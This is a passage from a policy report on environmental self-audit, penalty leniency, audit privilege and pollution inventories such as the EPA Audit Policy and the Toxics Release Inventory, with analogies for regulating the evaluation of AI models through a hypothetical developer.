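*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a proposal for AI audits, advises that a regulator or accreditation body should choose auditors or a central fund should pay them, and the experiment supports this advice. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money, including insurers and an industry levy, but don't recommend one because there is little evidence on how well they work. Rotating auditors, another common suggestion, was already compulsory in Gujarat and hadn't prevented the false reports.

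Copying the whole scheme for AI would be difficult. The colleges could measure the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the result with a fixed limit. But two competent evaluators could honestly disagree about whether Tern 2 gives "significant help", so a bonus for matching a second evaluator might reward conformity instead of accuracy. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, while only a handful of organisations can test an AI model for help with biological weapons. If two are available, choosing one at random is only slightly better than letting Larkfield choose.

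Besides secure pay, an evaluator needs control over the other resources its tests depend on. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects and three international joint tests. Evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computing power, model access or money it needed were at most partly independent. In one joint test, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. Even if a central fund paid Larkfield's evaluator, Larkfield could still limit what the evaluator saw or published unless the law guaranteed access and the right to publish.

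Finally, someone has to act on what the evaluator finds. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had the water or electricity cut off at almost 10% of the plants, so their owners had good reason to fear an honest audit. Larkfield would have much less to fear from an honest evaluator if no regulator could reclassify Tern 2.

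## Do firms report their own serious problems when promised leniency?

When a regulator promises leniency, firms report their own violations, but mostly minor ones. The best evidence comes from the records of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which since 1995 has reduced penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a firm reports a violation whenever the reduced penalty is no higher than what it expects to pay if it stays silent.

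### What the EPA waives

Civil penalties under US environmental law generally have two parts. One depends on how serious the violation was, which the EPA calls its gravity. The other takes back whatever the company gained by breaking the law. Under the Audit Policy, the EPA waives all of the gravity part if the company meets nine conditions:

1. It found the violation through an audit or a system for managing compliance.
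2. It found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law requires.
3. It told the EPA in writing within 21 days of the discovery.
4. It did so before a regulator would probably have found out, from its own investigation or from someone else.
5. It corrected the violation, in most cases within 60 days of the discovery.
6. It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at that site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its sites in the past five.
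8. The violation did no serious harm, could not have created an imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an order or consent agreement.
9. It cooperated.

A company that meets all the conditions except the first still gets a 75% reduction. The EPA also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution of companies that qualify, and it doesn't routinely ask for their audit reports. It may still collect the second part of the penalty, which covers the company's gains.

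Two of the conditions exclude many serious violations from the scheme. The eighth excludes violations that have done serious harm. This is understandable, since few people would want a company to escape punishment for poisoning a river by reporting it. The second excludes anything a company learns from compulsory monitoring. If a plant's permit requires it to sample its waste water and the samples reveal an illegal discharge, the plant can't use the policy.

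Since December 2015, companies have made most of their disclosures through a website, eDisclosure. The EPA sorts these disclosures into two categories. The first is for violations of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA), which requires companies to tell the authorities about hazardous chemicals on their sites. If a company certifies that it met every condition, the system automatically confirms that the company owes no penalty, and the EPA spot-checks some of these cases later. Failures to report a chemical release don't qualify for this category, and neither do violations that brought the company a significant financial gain.

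Those violations, and all violations of other laws, go into the second category, where the company receives only a letter of acknowledgement. The EPA decides whether to reduce the penalty if and when it considers taking action. A company that forgot to file a form therefore learns immediately that it is safe from penalties, while one that reports illegal emissions must admit them without knowing whether its penalty will be reduced.

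The EPA is supposed to screen the second category for crimes and imminent dangers. The EPA Office of Inspector General's 2022 report *Additional Internal Controls Would Improve the EPA's System for Electronic Disclosure* found that the agency could not be sure it was doing this effectively. Some regional offices did not have access to the system, according to JD Supra's *Agency Watchdog*. The EPA promised national guidance, training and ways of measuring its reviews by September 2023.

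### The policy in 2025 and 2026

The EPA's Audit Policy is still in force. Between 1995 and 2020, more than 10,000 companies and other organisations used the agency's self-disclosure policies to report violations at nearly 28,000 facilities (EPA, 2021). More than half of the violations were failures to report under EPCRA. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the agency received 538 disclosures or audit agreements with new owners, covering 957 facilities (EPA, *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report*, 2026). The yearly number of disclosures and agreements has stayed between 527 and 665 since 2016.

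In a December 2025 memo, the EPA told its enforcement staff to put "compliance first". Sidley's *EPA Memo Emphasizes “Compliance First” Enforcement Approach* (2025) reports that the EPA wants violations resolved promptly, partly through incentives for voluntary audits and self-disclosure. But the memo doesn't change the penalties, and Mondaq's *Navigating EPA's New Enforcement Playbook* argues that companies therefore have little new reason to audit themselves.

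The memo could reduce disclosures if companies conclude that the EPA is less likely to catch them, because a firm that expects no punishment has little reason to seek leniency. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Shift to Prioritize Compliance Seen Easing Enforcement Focus* (2025) quotes environmental advocates who fear that pollution will rise for this reason, and lawyers who think the effect depends on how the EPA applies the memo. *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (Aldhous, 2026) describes a broad retreat from enforcement.

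The EPA's figures are mixed. It concluded 2,127 civil cases in fiscal 2025, the most in nine years, but only 49 of them in court, the fewest in ten years. Former officials credit the Biden administration with the good results, as Bogardus (2026) reports in *Trump EPA touts enforcement. Ex-staffers credit Biden*. The fiscal year ended before the memo came out, so the figures can't show its effect.

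### Which violations firms disclose

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared about 3,400 violations in 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999 with more than 20,000 that the EPA uncovered by its standard methods in the same years. The EPA handled most of those 20,000-plus violations in its own administrative proceedings and took the rest to court.

| | Disclosed by firms | EPA administrative cases | EPA court cases |
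|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.7% | 3.6% |
| Violations of EPCRA | 72.2% | 10.6% | 1.6% |
| Unauthorised discharges into water | 0.0% | 11.0% | 4.4% |
| Average fine per violation, before any reduction | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

One of the largest cases involved the telephone company GTE. Of 600 violations the EPA publicised, 511 were failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid, at 229 sites. The EPA then reached agreements with ten other telecommunications companies over 1,300 more violations, also mostly reporting failures. The number of disclosures is therefore a poor measure of what the policy achieves.

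A reporting failure can be serious, since firefighters need to know what is stored in a burning building, so Pfaff and Sanchirico used fines as a rough measure of severity. Even among violations of the same section of the same law, those that firms disclosed usually drew lower fines than those the EPA found. Among the ten sections that firms most often reported breaking, the only exceptions were two sections of EPCRA.

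The data have some weaknesses. Three very large cases account for 1,493 of the disclosed violations, although reporting failures still make up over 70% when each case counts only once. The fine is missing for about half of the EPA's standard cases. More importantly, the comparison group includes only violations that the EPA looked for and found. If its inspectors concentrate on emissions, the comparison makes firms' disclosures look more trivial than they are. The policy's exclusions, especially of anything found through compulsory monitoring, could also explain a good part of the gap.

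Pfaff and Sanchirico's most convincing explanation concerns how the EPA calculates penalties. Let *F* be the total fine, *x* the share of it that reflects gravity, and *p* the chance that the EPA will find the violation by itself. A firm that reports pays only the part the EPA doesn't waive, *F*(1 − *x*). A firm that stays silent expects to pay *pF*. Reporting is cheaper if

*x* > 1 − *p*

Raising all fines in proportion would not bring in more disclosures, because what matters is the share of the fine that the EPA is willing to waive, not its size. GTE had gained only $52,264 by not reporting its batteries, while the gravity part of its fine, which the EPA could waive, was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. Reporting therefore made sense for GTE if it saw more than about a 2% chance of getting caught. If a factory had saved so much money by not replacing a filter that gravity made up only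 40% of its fine, it would gain from reporting only if the chance of detection was above 60%.

The data were too limited to test this explanation properly. Pfaff and Sanchirico knew the two parts of the fine for only seven other cases, and in five of those the firm's gain was 2% or less of the total. They also suggest that missing paperwork may be cheaper to find than illegal emissions, that admitting to emissions may invite private lawsuits, and that some firms may confess to small violations to distract the EPA from large ones.

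Some firms may also find serious violations and fix them without telling anyone. That would be good for the environment but wouldn't appear in the EPA's records, so a shortage of serious disclosures doesn't show that self-audits fail to find serious problems.

### Whether inspections prompt disclosure

If fear of detection drives disclosure, firms should disclose more after an inspection. The evidence is divided. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, cite two earlier studies, their own from 2008 and Stretesky and Gabriel's from 2005, that associate self-disclosure with more inspections and enforcement actions. But a case-control study from 2006 found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions made companies more likely to use the EPA's Audit Policy. It compared all 551 companies that had used the policy in fiscal 1999 and 2000 with 551 chosen at random from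 the thousands that the EPA had caught breaking environmental law in the same period. Large companies were more likely than small ones to use the policy, and companies used it more often to disclose failures to report than to disclose emissions or permit violations.

The choice of comparison group may explain much of the disagreement. Companies that the EPA has caught tend to have been inspected. In an invented example, suppose inspectors visited 20% of ordinary plants in the past year, 40% of those that later disclosed a violation and 60% of those that the EPA caught. The disclosers would look heavily inspected compared with ordinary plants but lightly inspected compared with the plants that the EPA caught, even if inspections prompted some of them to disclose. The 2006 study also compared whole companies, so an effect at a single inspected plant could go undetected in the records of a company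 that owned dozens.

The association between inspections and disclosure doesn't prove that inspections cause disclosure either. Inspectors may go where they expect problems, and plants with more problems have more to disclose. The EPA has also run campaigns inviting particular industries to re-examine themselves and report what they find, so the agency's interest in an industry could increase both inspections and disclosures.

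The EPA's national totals suggest, if only roughly, that the number of disclosures doesn't closely follow the number of federal on-site inspections. Those inspections fell from 8,173 in fiscal 2019 to 3,201 in 2020 and 3,305 in 2021, while disclosures fell from 635 to 575 and then rose to 665, the highest number in the decade. This evidence is inconclusive because the EPA did many more checks remotely in those years and the states have inspectors too. An inspection probably does prompt some plants to disclose violations, but the effect is uncertain, and nobody has shown that it leads them to disclose serious ones.

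### Whether disclosers improve

A disclosure could still be useful as a sign that a company is looking for its own mistakes. Toffel and Short tested this on facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, in a working paper later published as a journal article in 2011. They matched 688 facilities that had disclosed a violation with about 19,300 that had not. Matched facilities were in the same industry and had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two years before the disclosure. They then followed both groups for up to five years.

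They measured accidents by counting "one-time releases", which are toxic emissions from events outside normal operations, such as a ruptured tank. After disclosing, facilities had about 20% fewer of these releases than expected from the matched facilities, or roughly 0.35 fewer a year. The sample had previously averaged 1.7 a year.

The improvement was concentrated in facilities with clean records, meaning no cited violation or enforcement action in the year of the disclosure or the two years before. Their releases fell by 23% compared with facilities with clean records that did not disclose. For facilities with poor records, the estimated fall was 7%, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two groups was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.06), so these results don't show that self-policing never helps a company with a bad record.

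Regulators also seem to have treated the two groups differently. Inspections of clean facilities fell by 23% after a disclosure, while inspections of facilities with poor records did not clearly change. A 2007 study by Stafford, which Toffel and Short cite, had already found that the EPA reduced its scrutiny of disclosers over two years. The EPA never promised this reward, and its staff disagreed on whether disclosers deserved it. A former EPA lawyer told the researchers that the agency tended to treat a disclosure as a "red flag". One inspector said a disclosure would make her less suspicious, but another said it would make him more suspicious.

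The drop in inspections makes the result on accidents harder to interpret. Facilities report their own one-time releases, and a plant that sees fewer inspectors may report them less carefully. But a plant that audits itself better should also notice more releases, which could raise the number reported. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

The disclosure policy also may not have caused the improvement. A plant that hires a capable environmental manager may disclose an old violation and prevent new spills in the same year, and it might have prevented them without any policy. Matching plants by their past records can't rule this out, so the study can't establish whether leniency makes plants safer. That may not matter much to an official deciding where to send inspectors, since a disclosure from a clean plant is a good sign either way.

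### The selection problem

A company voluntarily discloses a violation only if it looks for it, finds it and decides to report it. Serious violations can go unreported because of a failure at any of these steps. Suppose the companies in an industry have committed 1,000 paperwork violations and 200 serious emissions violations. They find 60% of the paperwork violations and report half of those, for 300 disclosures. They find 30% of the emissions violations but report only 5% of those, for three disclosures. Serious violations then make up one-sixth of all violations but only about 1% of disclosures. A regulator who treated the disclosures as a representative sample would greatly underestimate the share of violations that are serious, even if every disclosure were true.

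Selection also helps reconcile the studies. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared violations and found that the disclosed ones were mostly minor. Toffel and Short compared facilities and found that some that disclosed did better afterwards. Both findings can be right because a well-run plant may report a missing form and also maintain its tanks. A disclosure seems to be better evidence about the company that makes it than about the worst problems in its industry, but the regulator still has to read it alongside the company's record.

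### What carries over to AI

A leniency scheme for AI would probably bring in reports of late system cards and missing summaries, but few admissions that a developer had misclassified a dangerous model. Late and missing documents are matters of fact, as are most environmental violations. An inspector can check, for example, whether a company sent the form about its batteries. But whether Tern 2 gives a novice "significant help" with a biological weapon is a judgement. If Larkfield's committee sincerely concludes that the model falls below the threshold, the company has no violation to report, even if its tests were poor.

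Even a developer that knew its classification was too low would have little reason to report it. In the earlier example, the stricter class would cost Larkfield $40 million and the maximum fine was $1 million. A regulator that copied the EPA's policy would waive the fine but take back the $40 million, forgiving only one forty-first of the total. By Pfaff and Sanchirico's formula, Larkfield would report only if it thought the chance of detection was above about 97%. The regulator could let Larkfield keep its past savings, but the company would still have to correct the violation by paying for the safeguards from then on. OpenAI's treatment of Astra suggests that developers have motives besides money, but a scheme that depends on those motives will work best with the companies that need it least.

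The EPA's definition of discovery might be worth borrowing. The 21 days begin as soon as anyone who works for the company or acts on its behalf has objectively good reason to think it may have broken the rules. One of the three biologists Larkfield hired to test Tern called the model's help serious. Under a similar rule for classifications, that opinion might be enough to start the reporting period, whatever the committee decided later. Larkfield would then have to report that a tester had called the help serious, but could still argue that the model was below the threshold. But developers might respond by hiring less critical testers, or by asking testers not to write anything down.

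Regulators of AI will also find it harder to learn which disclosures to trust. Toffel and Short could compare 688 disclosers with thousands of similar plants, and most had long inspection records. Only about a dozen companies have published safety frameworks of the kind METR compared, and none has a long record with a regulator. A duty to register every classification would remove the choice of whether to file, but Larkfield would still decide how thoroughly to test the model before filing.

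## What happens when the law keeps self-audits secret?

In the 1990s many American states made companies' environmental self-audits secret, and most also waived penalties for violations that companies found and reported themselves. Secrecy may have reduced violations and pollution a little, while a complete waiver of penalties seems to have increased pollution. The evidence for both effects is thin. This matters for AI because a register can require Larkfield to file an entry, but how hard the company looks for danger in Tern 2 depends partly on what others can do with its findings.

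### One report under two rules

Self-audit privilege lets a company keep its internal compliance audit out of court or withhold it from the regulator. Audit immunity waives or reduces the penalty for a violation that the company finds and discloses itself.

Suppose a paint factory hires an engineer to check whether it complies with the law. She reports that a tank has leaked solvent vapour above the legal limit since January, and that the plant manager knew by February but postponed the repair to save money. The factory fixes the tank and tells the state about the leak.

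| State law | Can the state or a neighbour use the engineer's report? | Can the state fine the factory for the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | Yes | Yes |
| Privilege only | No | Yes, with other evidence |
| Immunity only | Yes | No |
| Both rules | No | No |

If the law granted only privilege, the state could still use the tank's maintenance records to prove the leak, because the privilege covers only the report. But the state would probably never learn that the manager knew in February. If the law granted only immunity, the factory would pay no fine, but a neighbour who had fallen ill could use the report to sue for damages.

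### How the state laws spread

Companies had some reason to fear their own audits. Pfaff and Sanchirico note that a disgruntled employee may leak the findings and that a court can make a loyal one testify about them. In the best-known case, the brewer Coors discovered that a practice it had thought harmless was breaking the emission rules, and it told Colorado's regulators. In July 1993 the state responded with the largest fine it had ever imposed for an air pollution violation, according to Volokh's *Carrots Over Sticks*. Creighton's *Colorado's Environmental Audit Privilege Statute* (1996) explains that the EPA had decided in 1986 not to ask for audit reports routinely, but companies did not think this gave them any certainty.

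Oregon passed the first privilege law in November 1993, and Colorado adopted both privilege and immunity in 1994. *Cooperation with Government Agencies Under Environmental Audit Privilege/Immunity Laws, Rules and Policies* covers 24 state privilege or immunity laws that existed by February 1998.

The laws have exceptions. Guerrero and Innes report in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (2008) that a company typically loses the privilege if it doesn't diligently correct the violation. It also can't use an audit to hide information that another law requires it to report. Of the 26 states they counted with either kind of law, 18 protected companies only in administrative and civil proceedings, so a criminal prosecutor could still use the evidence.

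The EPA refused to recognise an audit privilege. In *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, Stoner and Miller (1999), writing as EPA officials, said that privilege laws restrict public access to environmental information and make it harder for states to enforce the rules. They added that the agency had used audits in few enforcement cases, so companies' fears rested more on perception than on reality. That is also an argument for the privilege, because an agency that rarely needs audit reports would lose little by giving them up. A better reason for refusing is that the few cases in which the agency does need them are probably serious and depend heavily on what a manager knew and when.

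The EPA also pressured states by threatening to take back their authority to run federal environmental programmes. Texas and Michigan amended their laws in 1997 to meet federal requirements on enforcement and public access. Illinois repealed its audit privilege in 2005, according to the EPA's list of *State Audit Privilege and Immunity Laws & Self-Disclosure Laws and Policies*. The EPA's Audit Policy reduces penalties without making anything secret.

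### The workplace regulator's compromise

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety law, adopted a compromise in July 2000. Its policy gives employers' voluntary self-audits no legal privilege, but OSHA promises not to ask for audit reports routinely at the start of an inspection and not to use them to decide which hazards to look for. It may still ask for the relevant part of a report if it has independent reason to believe a particular hazard exists.

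If an employer finds a hazard through a self-audit, corrects it before an inspection or accident, and takes steps to prevent a recurrence, OSHA won't issue a citation. If the employer is still fixing the problem when the inspector arrives but is protecting workers in the meantime, OSHA treats the audit as a sign of good faith, not as proof of a wilful violation.

Unlike the EPA, OSHA doesn't require the employer to report the hazard to it. This makes the policy easy to use, but if the employer quietly repairs a dangerous machine, OSHA and other factories with the same machine may never learn of the danger.

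### Why secrecy could help or harm

Supporters of privilege argue that companies search harder for problems when nobody can use the findings against them. Opponents object that secrecy keeps the findings from people who need them. A worker at the paint factory who developed a lung disease might need the engineer's report to show that the manager had known about the vapour, and a neighbour might need it to learn that there had been a leak.

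Guerrero and Innes put both sides of the argument into a model. A company that doesn't audit itself expects to pay

*x* + *r*(*pf* + *s*)

Here *x* is what it spends on preventing accidents, *r* is the chance of an inspection and *p* is the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises. If an inspector comes, the company pays a fine *f* for any accident and an expected penalty *s* for careless precautions. A company that audits itself and reports its accidents expects to pay

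*x* + *pf*ₛ + *rs*ₐ

plus the cost of the audit. The fine for a reported accident, *f*ₛ, is lower than *f*. The penalty for carelessness, *s*ₐ, is higher than *s*, because the audit gives the inspector a guide to the company's mistakes.

Privilege brings *s*ₐ back down to *s*, and complete immunity reduces *f*ₛ to the cost of cleaning up. Both make auditing more attractive but weaken the incentive to spend on prevention. Theory alone can't show which effect is larger. Guerrero and Innes guessed that, on balance, privilege would reduce pollution and complete immunity would increase it, because a company with immunity pays no fine for an accident it reports. An inspector can still penalise the company for carelessness.

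### Whether companies audited and disclosed more

In the late 1990s the National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed environmental managers at 988 manufacturing plants. Stoner and Miller report that 78% of plants audited themselves in states with a privilege or immunity law, 82% in states with only an audit policy and 80% in states with neither. The shares that had ever disclosed a violation found in an audit were 28%, 29% and 29%, respectively. Of the managers who knew their state had an audit law, 62% thought it had not affected their company's audits.

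Stoner and Miller concluded that the promised benefits "simply do not exist", which is too strong. Only 41% of the plants approached took part, and a survey of this size could miss a difference of a few percentage points. The survey also grouped privilege and immunity laws together. Most importantly, it counted audits without measuring how thorough they were, although supporters expect privilege to make companies more candid as well as to make them audit more often.

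Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, estimated the effects of privilege and immunity separately, using data on about 631,000 facilities that handle hazardous waste. Of these, 325 disclosed a violation to the EPA in 2001. For a typical facility, a state immunity law roughly doubled the chance of disclosure, from about two in 10,000 to four in 10,000. Privilege had no significant effect, which makes sense because it may make auditing safer but gives a company no direct reason to report what it finds. Among the roughly 35,000 largest producers of waste, however, the effect of immunity was smaller and could have been due to chance. The data may also leave out violations that companies disclosed only to their state.

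### Whether violations and pollution fell

For *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (2005), Stafford followed about 9,500 large hazardous waste facilities from 1992 to 2001. Inspectors discover violations only at the facilities they visit, and they tend to visit those they suspect. She therefore estimated the chance of an inspection and the chance of a violation together. She gives results for a typical facility as each rule is added to the ones above it.

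| Rules in force | Chance of inspection in a year | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 21% |
| EPA Audit Policy | 31% | 18% |
| State privilege added | 28% | 15% |
| State immunity added | 32% | 16% |
| State self-policing law added | 22% | 12% |

In her classification, a self-policing law offers leniency for disclosure and generally doesn't require an audit. Privilege and self-policing laws were associated with fewer violations, even though inspectors came less often. Immunity laws were associated with slightly more violations, but the estimate was only about one and a half times its standard error, so the true effect could easily be zero.

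The finding on privilege has a weakness too, because Stafford could count only violations that inspectors detected. If privilege deprives inspectors of useful documents, they may detect fewer violations even if companies commit just as many. Her measure also treats a missing label the same as a leaking landfill, because a facility counts as a violator for any violation.

Guerrero and Innes looked at toxic emissions instead. They compared 93 industries across all 50 states from 1989 to 2003, allowing for lasting differences between industries in different states and for nationwide changes from year to year. They estimated that privilege reduced emissions by 8% to 16%, depending on the model, and that complete immunity increased them by 5% to 12%. Clean-air inspections fell by 5% to 15% under privilege and rose by 7% to 17% under immunity.

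A later version of the analysis covered only 172 regulated air pollutants and produced much larger estimates for laws limited to civil and administrative cases. It estimated that privilege reduced pollution by about 35% and immunity increased it by about 27%. The direction of the effects was unchanged, and Guerrero and Innes (2013), in *Self-Policing Statutes*, again concluded that privilege tends to reduce pollution, though the size of the effect clearly depends on which pollutants are counted and how.

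The evidence on each rule's separate effect also comes from very few states. Of the 22 states that Guerrero and Innes counted as having immunity, 20 also had privilege, and only four states had privilege alone. Apart from differences in when states passed their laws, researchers have only these six states for separating the two effects. Researchers and the EPA disagree about which states these are. Stafford counted only Rhode Island as having immunity without privilege, Guerrero and Innes added New Jersey, and the EPA's list includes Minnesota too.

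States didn't adopt these laws at random, either. Stafford (2006), in *State Adoption of Environmental Audit Initiatives*, found that politics and relations with the federal government influenced their decisions more than environmental conditions did. The same politics might affect how many inspectors a state employs. Guerrero and Innes controlled for presidential voting, income and Sierra Club membership, among other factors, but no set of controls is complete. They also had to rely on companies' own reports of their emissions.

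Two studies with different data associate privilege with better results, which is a reason not to dismiss it. But privilege is supposed to work by encouraging audits, and the survey found no more audits in states with these laws than in states without them. If privilege did reduce pollution, it may have done so by leading companies to audit more thoroughly, but nobody has measured that.

### Privileged tests of AI models

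An AI developer can already try to keep some evaluations secret through attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. Suppose Larkfield's lawyers hire the three biologists who test Tern 2 and have them report to the legal department. Larkfield might then withhold one biologist's memo calling the model's help serious, and the lawyers' advice on whether the law requires the stricter class.

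In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that this privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts, so a court could still make Larkfield answer questions about what Tern 2 did in the test. But an investigator would have to know enough to ask. Hiring testers through lawyers doesn't always keep their reports secret. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. A developer that tests every model before release might face the same objection.

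A new privilege for AI evaluations could be broader and more certain. The case for one is strongest for tests that no law requires. California has sued OpenAI, accusing it of overlooking warning signs. Lawyers at other companies may therefore decide it is safer not to record such signs, and a researcher who expects to see her email in court may leave out her doubts. Privilege would reduce the fear that written records will be used in court.

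But secrecy would probably harm the public more in AI than it did in pollution. An inspector can measure the vapour around a paint factory without reading the engineer's report, but Larkfield's own results may be the only evidence about versions of Tern 2 that outsiders can't test. The state privileges also didn't cover information that companies had to report by law, so regulators were still receiving that information when any benefits arose. An AI privilege with the same exception couldn't cover the thresholds and test results that a developer has to publish, but it might still keep the dissenting biologist's memo secret.

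The EPA has offered leniency without secrecy. In 1996 its Midwest office wrote to 22 steel mini-mills, offered reduced penalties to those that audited themselves and announced that it would inspect such mills the following year. Stoner and Miller report that 12 disclosed violations and paid no penalty for them. But in 1998 the agency invited about 1,000 organic chemical plants to do the same and received only about 45 disclosures, though many covered several plants (Stoner and Gibson, 1999, *EPA's Audit Policy Spells Success for Corporate Users, EPA, the Public*). Neither campaign had a comparison group. Companies may have responded better to a definite inspection than to the possibility of one, but the industries also differed in other ways.

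The best-known proposal for an AI safe harbour would protect outside testers rather than developers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue independent researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research. Under this proposal, the microbiologist could probe Tern 2 without fear of losing access, but she still couldn't see Larkfield's own tests.

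For those tests, a regulator could adapt OSHA's rule on wilful violations. Larkfield would have to hand over the dissenting memo, and the regulator could use it to move Tern 2 above the threshold. But if Larkfield had disclosed the memo promptly and added safeguards while the regulator considered it, the regulator would not treat the memo as proof of deliberate misclassification. This would help an honest developer that worries about how its records will look in court. It would do little to persuade a developer that wants to avoid the $40 million cost of the stricter class, and it wouldn't stop injured people from using the memo in lawsuits unless a legislature extended the protection to those cases.

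## Do public pollution inventories tell the truth and change behaviour?

A public inventory makes a company publish findings that audit privilege would let it keep secret. In the best-studied example, the US Toxics Release Inventory, more than 20,000 industrial facilities report each year how much of certain chemicals they release. Publication seems to have led some companies to pollute less, though part of the apparent improvement may come from facilities that dropped below the reporting thresholds. Some of the published figures are also wrong, and outsiders usually need their own measurements to spot a false one.

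### How the inventory works

In December 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A chemical release in West Virginia soon afterwards sent about 150 people to hospital. Congress responded in 1986 with EPCRA, the law that GTE later broke by not telling the authorities about its batteries. The act led the EPA to set up the inventory, and facilities first reported their releases for 1987.

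A facility must report on a chemical if it belongs to a listed industry, has at least ten full-time employees and handles enough of the chemical in a year. The threshold is normally 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) for a chemical the facility makes or processes, and 10,000 pounds for one it uses in another way, for example as a cleaning solvent. For mercury it is only ten pounds. These thresholds apply to the amount handled, which may be far more than the amount that escapes. The American list contains 799 individual chemicals and 33 groups of chemicals, according to *Pollutant Release and Transfer Registers (PRTRs) as a Cornerstone* (Peng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a review of such inventories around the world.

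The facility must then report its releases to air, water and land, but it can estimate them. It may use monitoring data, published emission factors (typical releases per unit of production), engineering calculations or a mass balance (the total it handled minus whatever it can account for). According to the Sierra Club (2023), facilities most often use the method that relies most on assumptions and subjective judgement. EPA's *Air Pollutant Report Help* acknowledges "a wide variation in accuracy".

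A small error in a mass balance can cause a large error in the reported release. Suppose a paint factory buys 30,000 pounds of solvent, calculates that 29,700 pounds went into its paint and reports the other 300 as released. If it overestimated the amount in the paint by 1%, it actually released almost 600 pounds. Peng and colleagues describe a survey of Japanese factories in which mass-balance estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Direct monitoring wasn't always better, because about half of the monitoring data came from factories that measured too rarely.

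American facilities must name the main method behind each figure they report, so readers can tell estimates from measurements. A company can claim a chemical's identity as a trade secret, and the public report then gives a generic name, but the company can't use this rule to hide the quantity.

EPA is still adding chemicals to the inventory. According to its *TRI Laws and Regulatory Activities*, it added nine PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, in January 2025 and another, with a lower reporting threshold, in February 2026. The first reports on the chemical added in 2026 cover releases from 1 January 2026 and are due by 1 July 2027, according to Water Online's *EPA Expands Toxic Chemical Reporting, Strengthening Transparency On PFAS Pollution* (2026), so a factory can wait up to 18 months to report a release.

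Neighbours also learn little about the danger from a figure in pounds, because a pound of one chemical can be far more toxic than a pound of another. The EPA has long published separate estimates of cancer risk from air pollution, which communities use to hold polluters accountable. But Mulkey (2026) reported in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* that this year's estimates were missing.

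Some facilities can leave out quantities by filing a short form certifying that they don't need to submit the detailed report. In December 2006 the EPA let more facilities do this to reduce their paperwork. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how much information the public would lose, and Congress reversed the change in 2009. As with the EU's shortened register entry, readers of the short form can see that a facility claims an exemption, but not the grounds for it.

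### How accurate the figures are

The EPA looks for suspicious reports. Its *TRI Data Quality* (2017) listed checks for large changes in releases, quantities that stayed identical for more than two years, and figures that differed from those the facility gave other EPA programmes. These checks can catch careless reports, but a company could pass them with false numbers that are plausible and consistent. The EPA Inspector General's *Data Used for Annual Toxics Release Inventory National Analysis* (2020) found that the data were 99% complete, but this doesn't show that they were accurate.

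De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared companies' reported emissions with measured air pollution. According to *Validity and Self-Reported Data* (Long, Stretesky and colleagues, 2023), they used readings from more than 5,000 EPA monitoring stations and the reported emissions of 12 pollutants from facilities within 50 km of a station. Companies had reported a 48% drop in emissions during the 1990s, but the monitors did not always record a similar fall.

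A mismatch between a company's reported emissions and the readings at a nearby monitor doesn't prove that the company lied. A monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and small businesses, and the wind may carry a factory's smoke away from it. Walker (2018), in *Effectiveness of the national pollutant release inventory as a policy tool*, compared the two for three Canadian facilities and found no under-reporting. At an oil and gas site in Alberta, reported emissions of sulphur dioxide rose sevenfold between 2002 and 2015, while the concentration at a nearby monitor hardly changed. The company had little reason to exaggerate its emissions, so the monitor probably missed much of the increase. Walker did not take wind direction into account.

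De Marchi and Hamilton also looked at the first digits of the reported figures. In many sets of numbers that vary over a wide range, about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. People who make up numbers tend to use first digits more evenly. If the monitors' readings for a chemical follow the pattern, companies' figures should too, but the companies' figures for lead and nitric acid did not. De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals. The test can't show which plants were responsible, or whether they lied or rounded a rough guess.

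Reporting can become more accurate without a greater threat of punishment. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahran, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) applied first-digit tests to lead reports from before and after the EPA tightened its rules in 2001. The reports became significantly more accurate, although both the chance of an audit and the expected penalty for misreporting had apparently fallen. Zahran and colleagues suggest that the new rule made companies invest in better reporting and that the public had become more aware of the dangers of lead. Poor reporting systems may therefore have caused some of the earlier errors.

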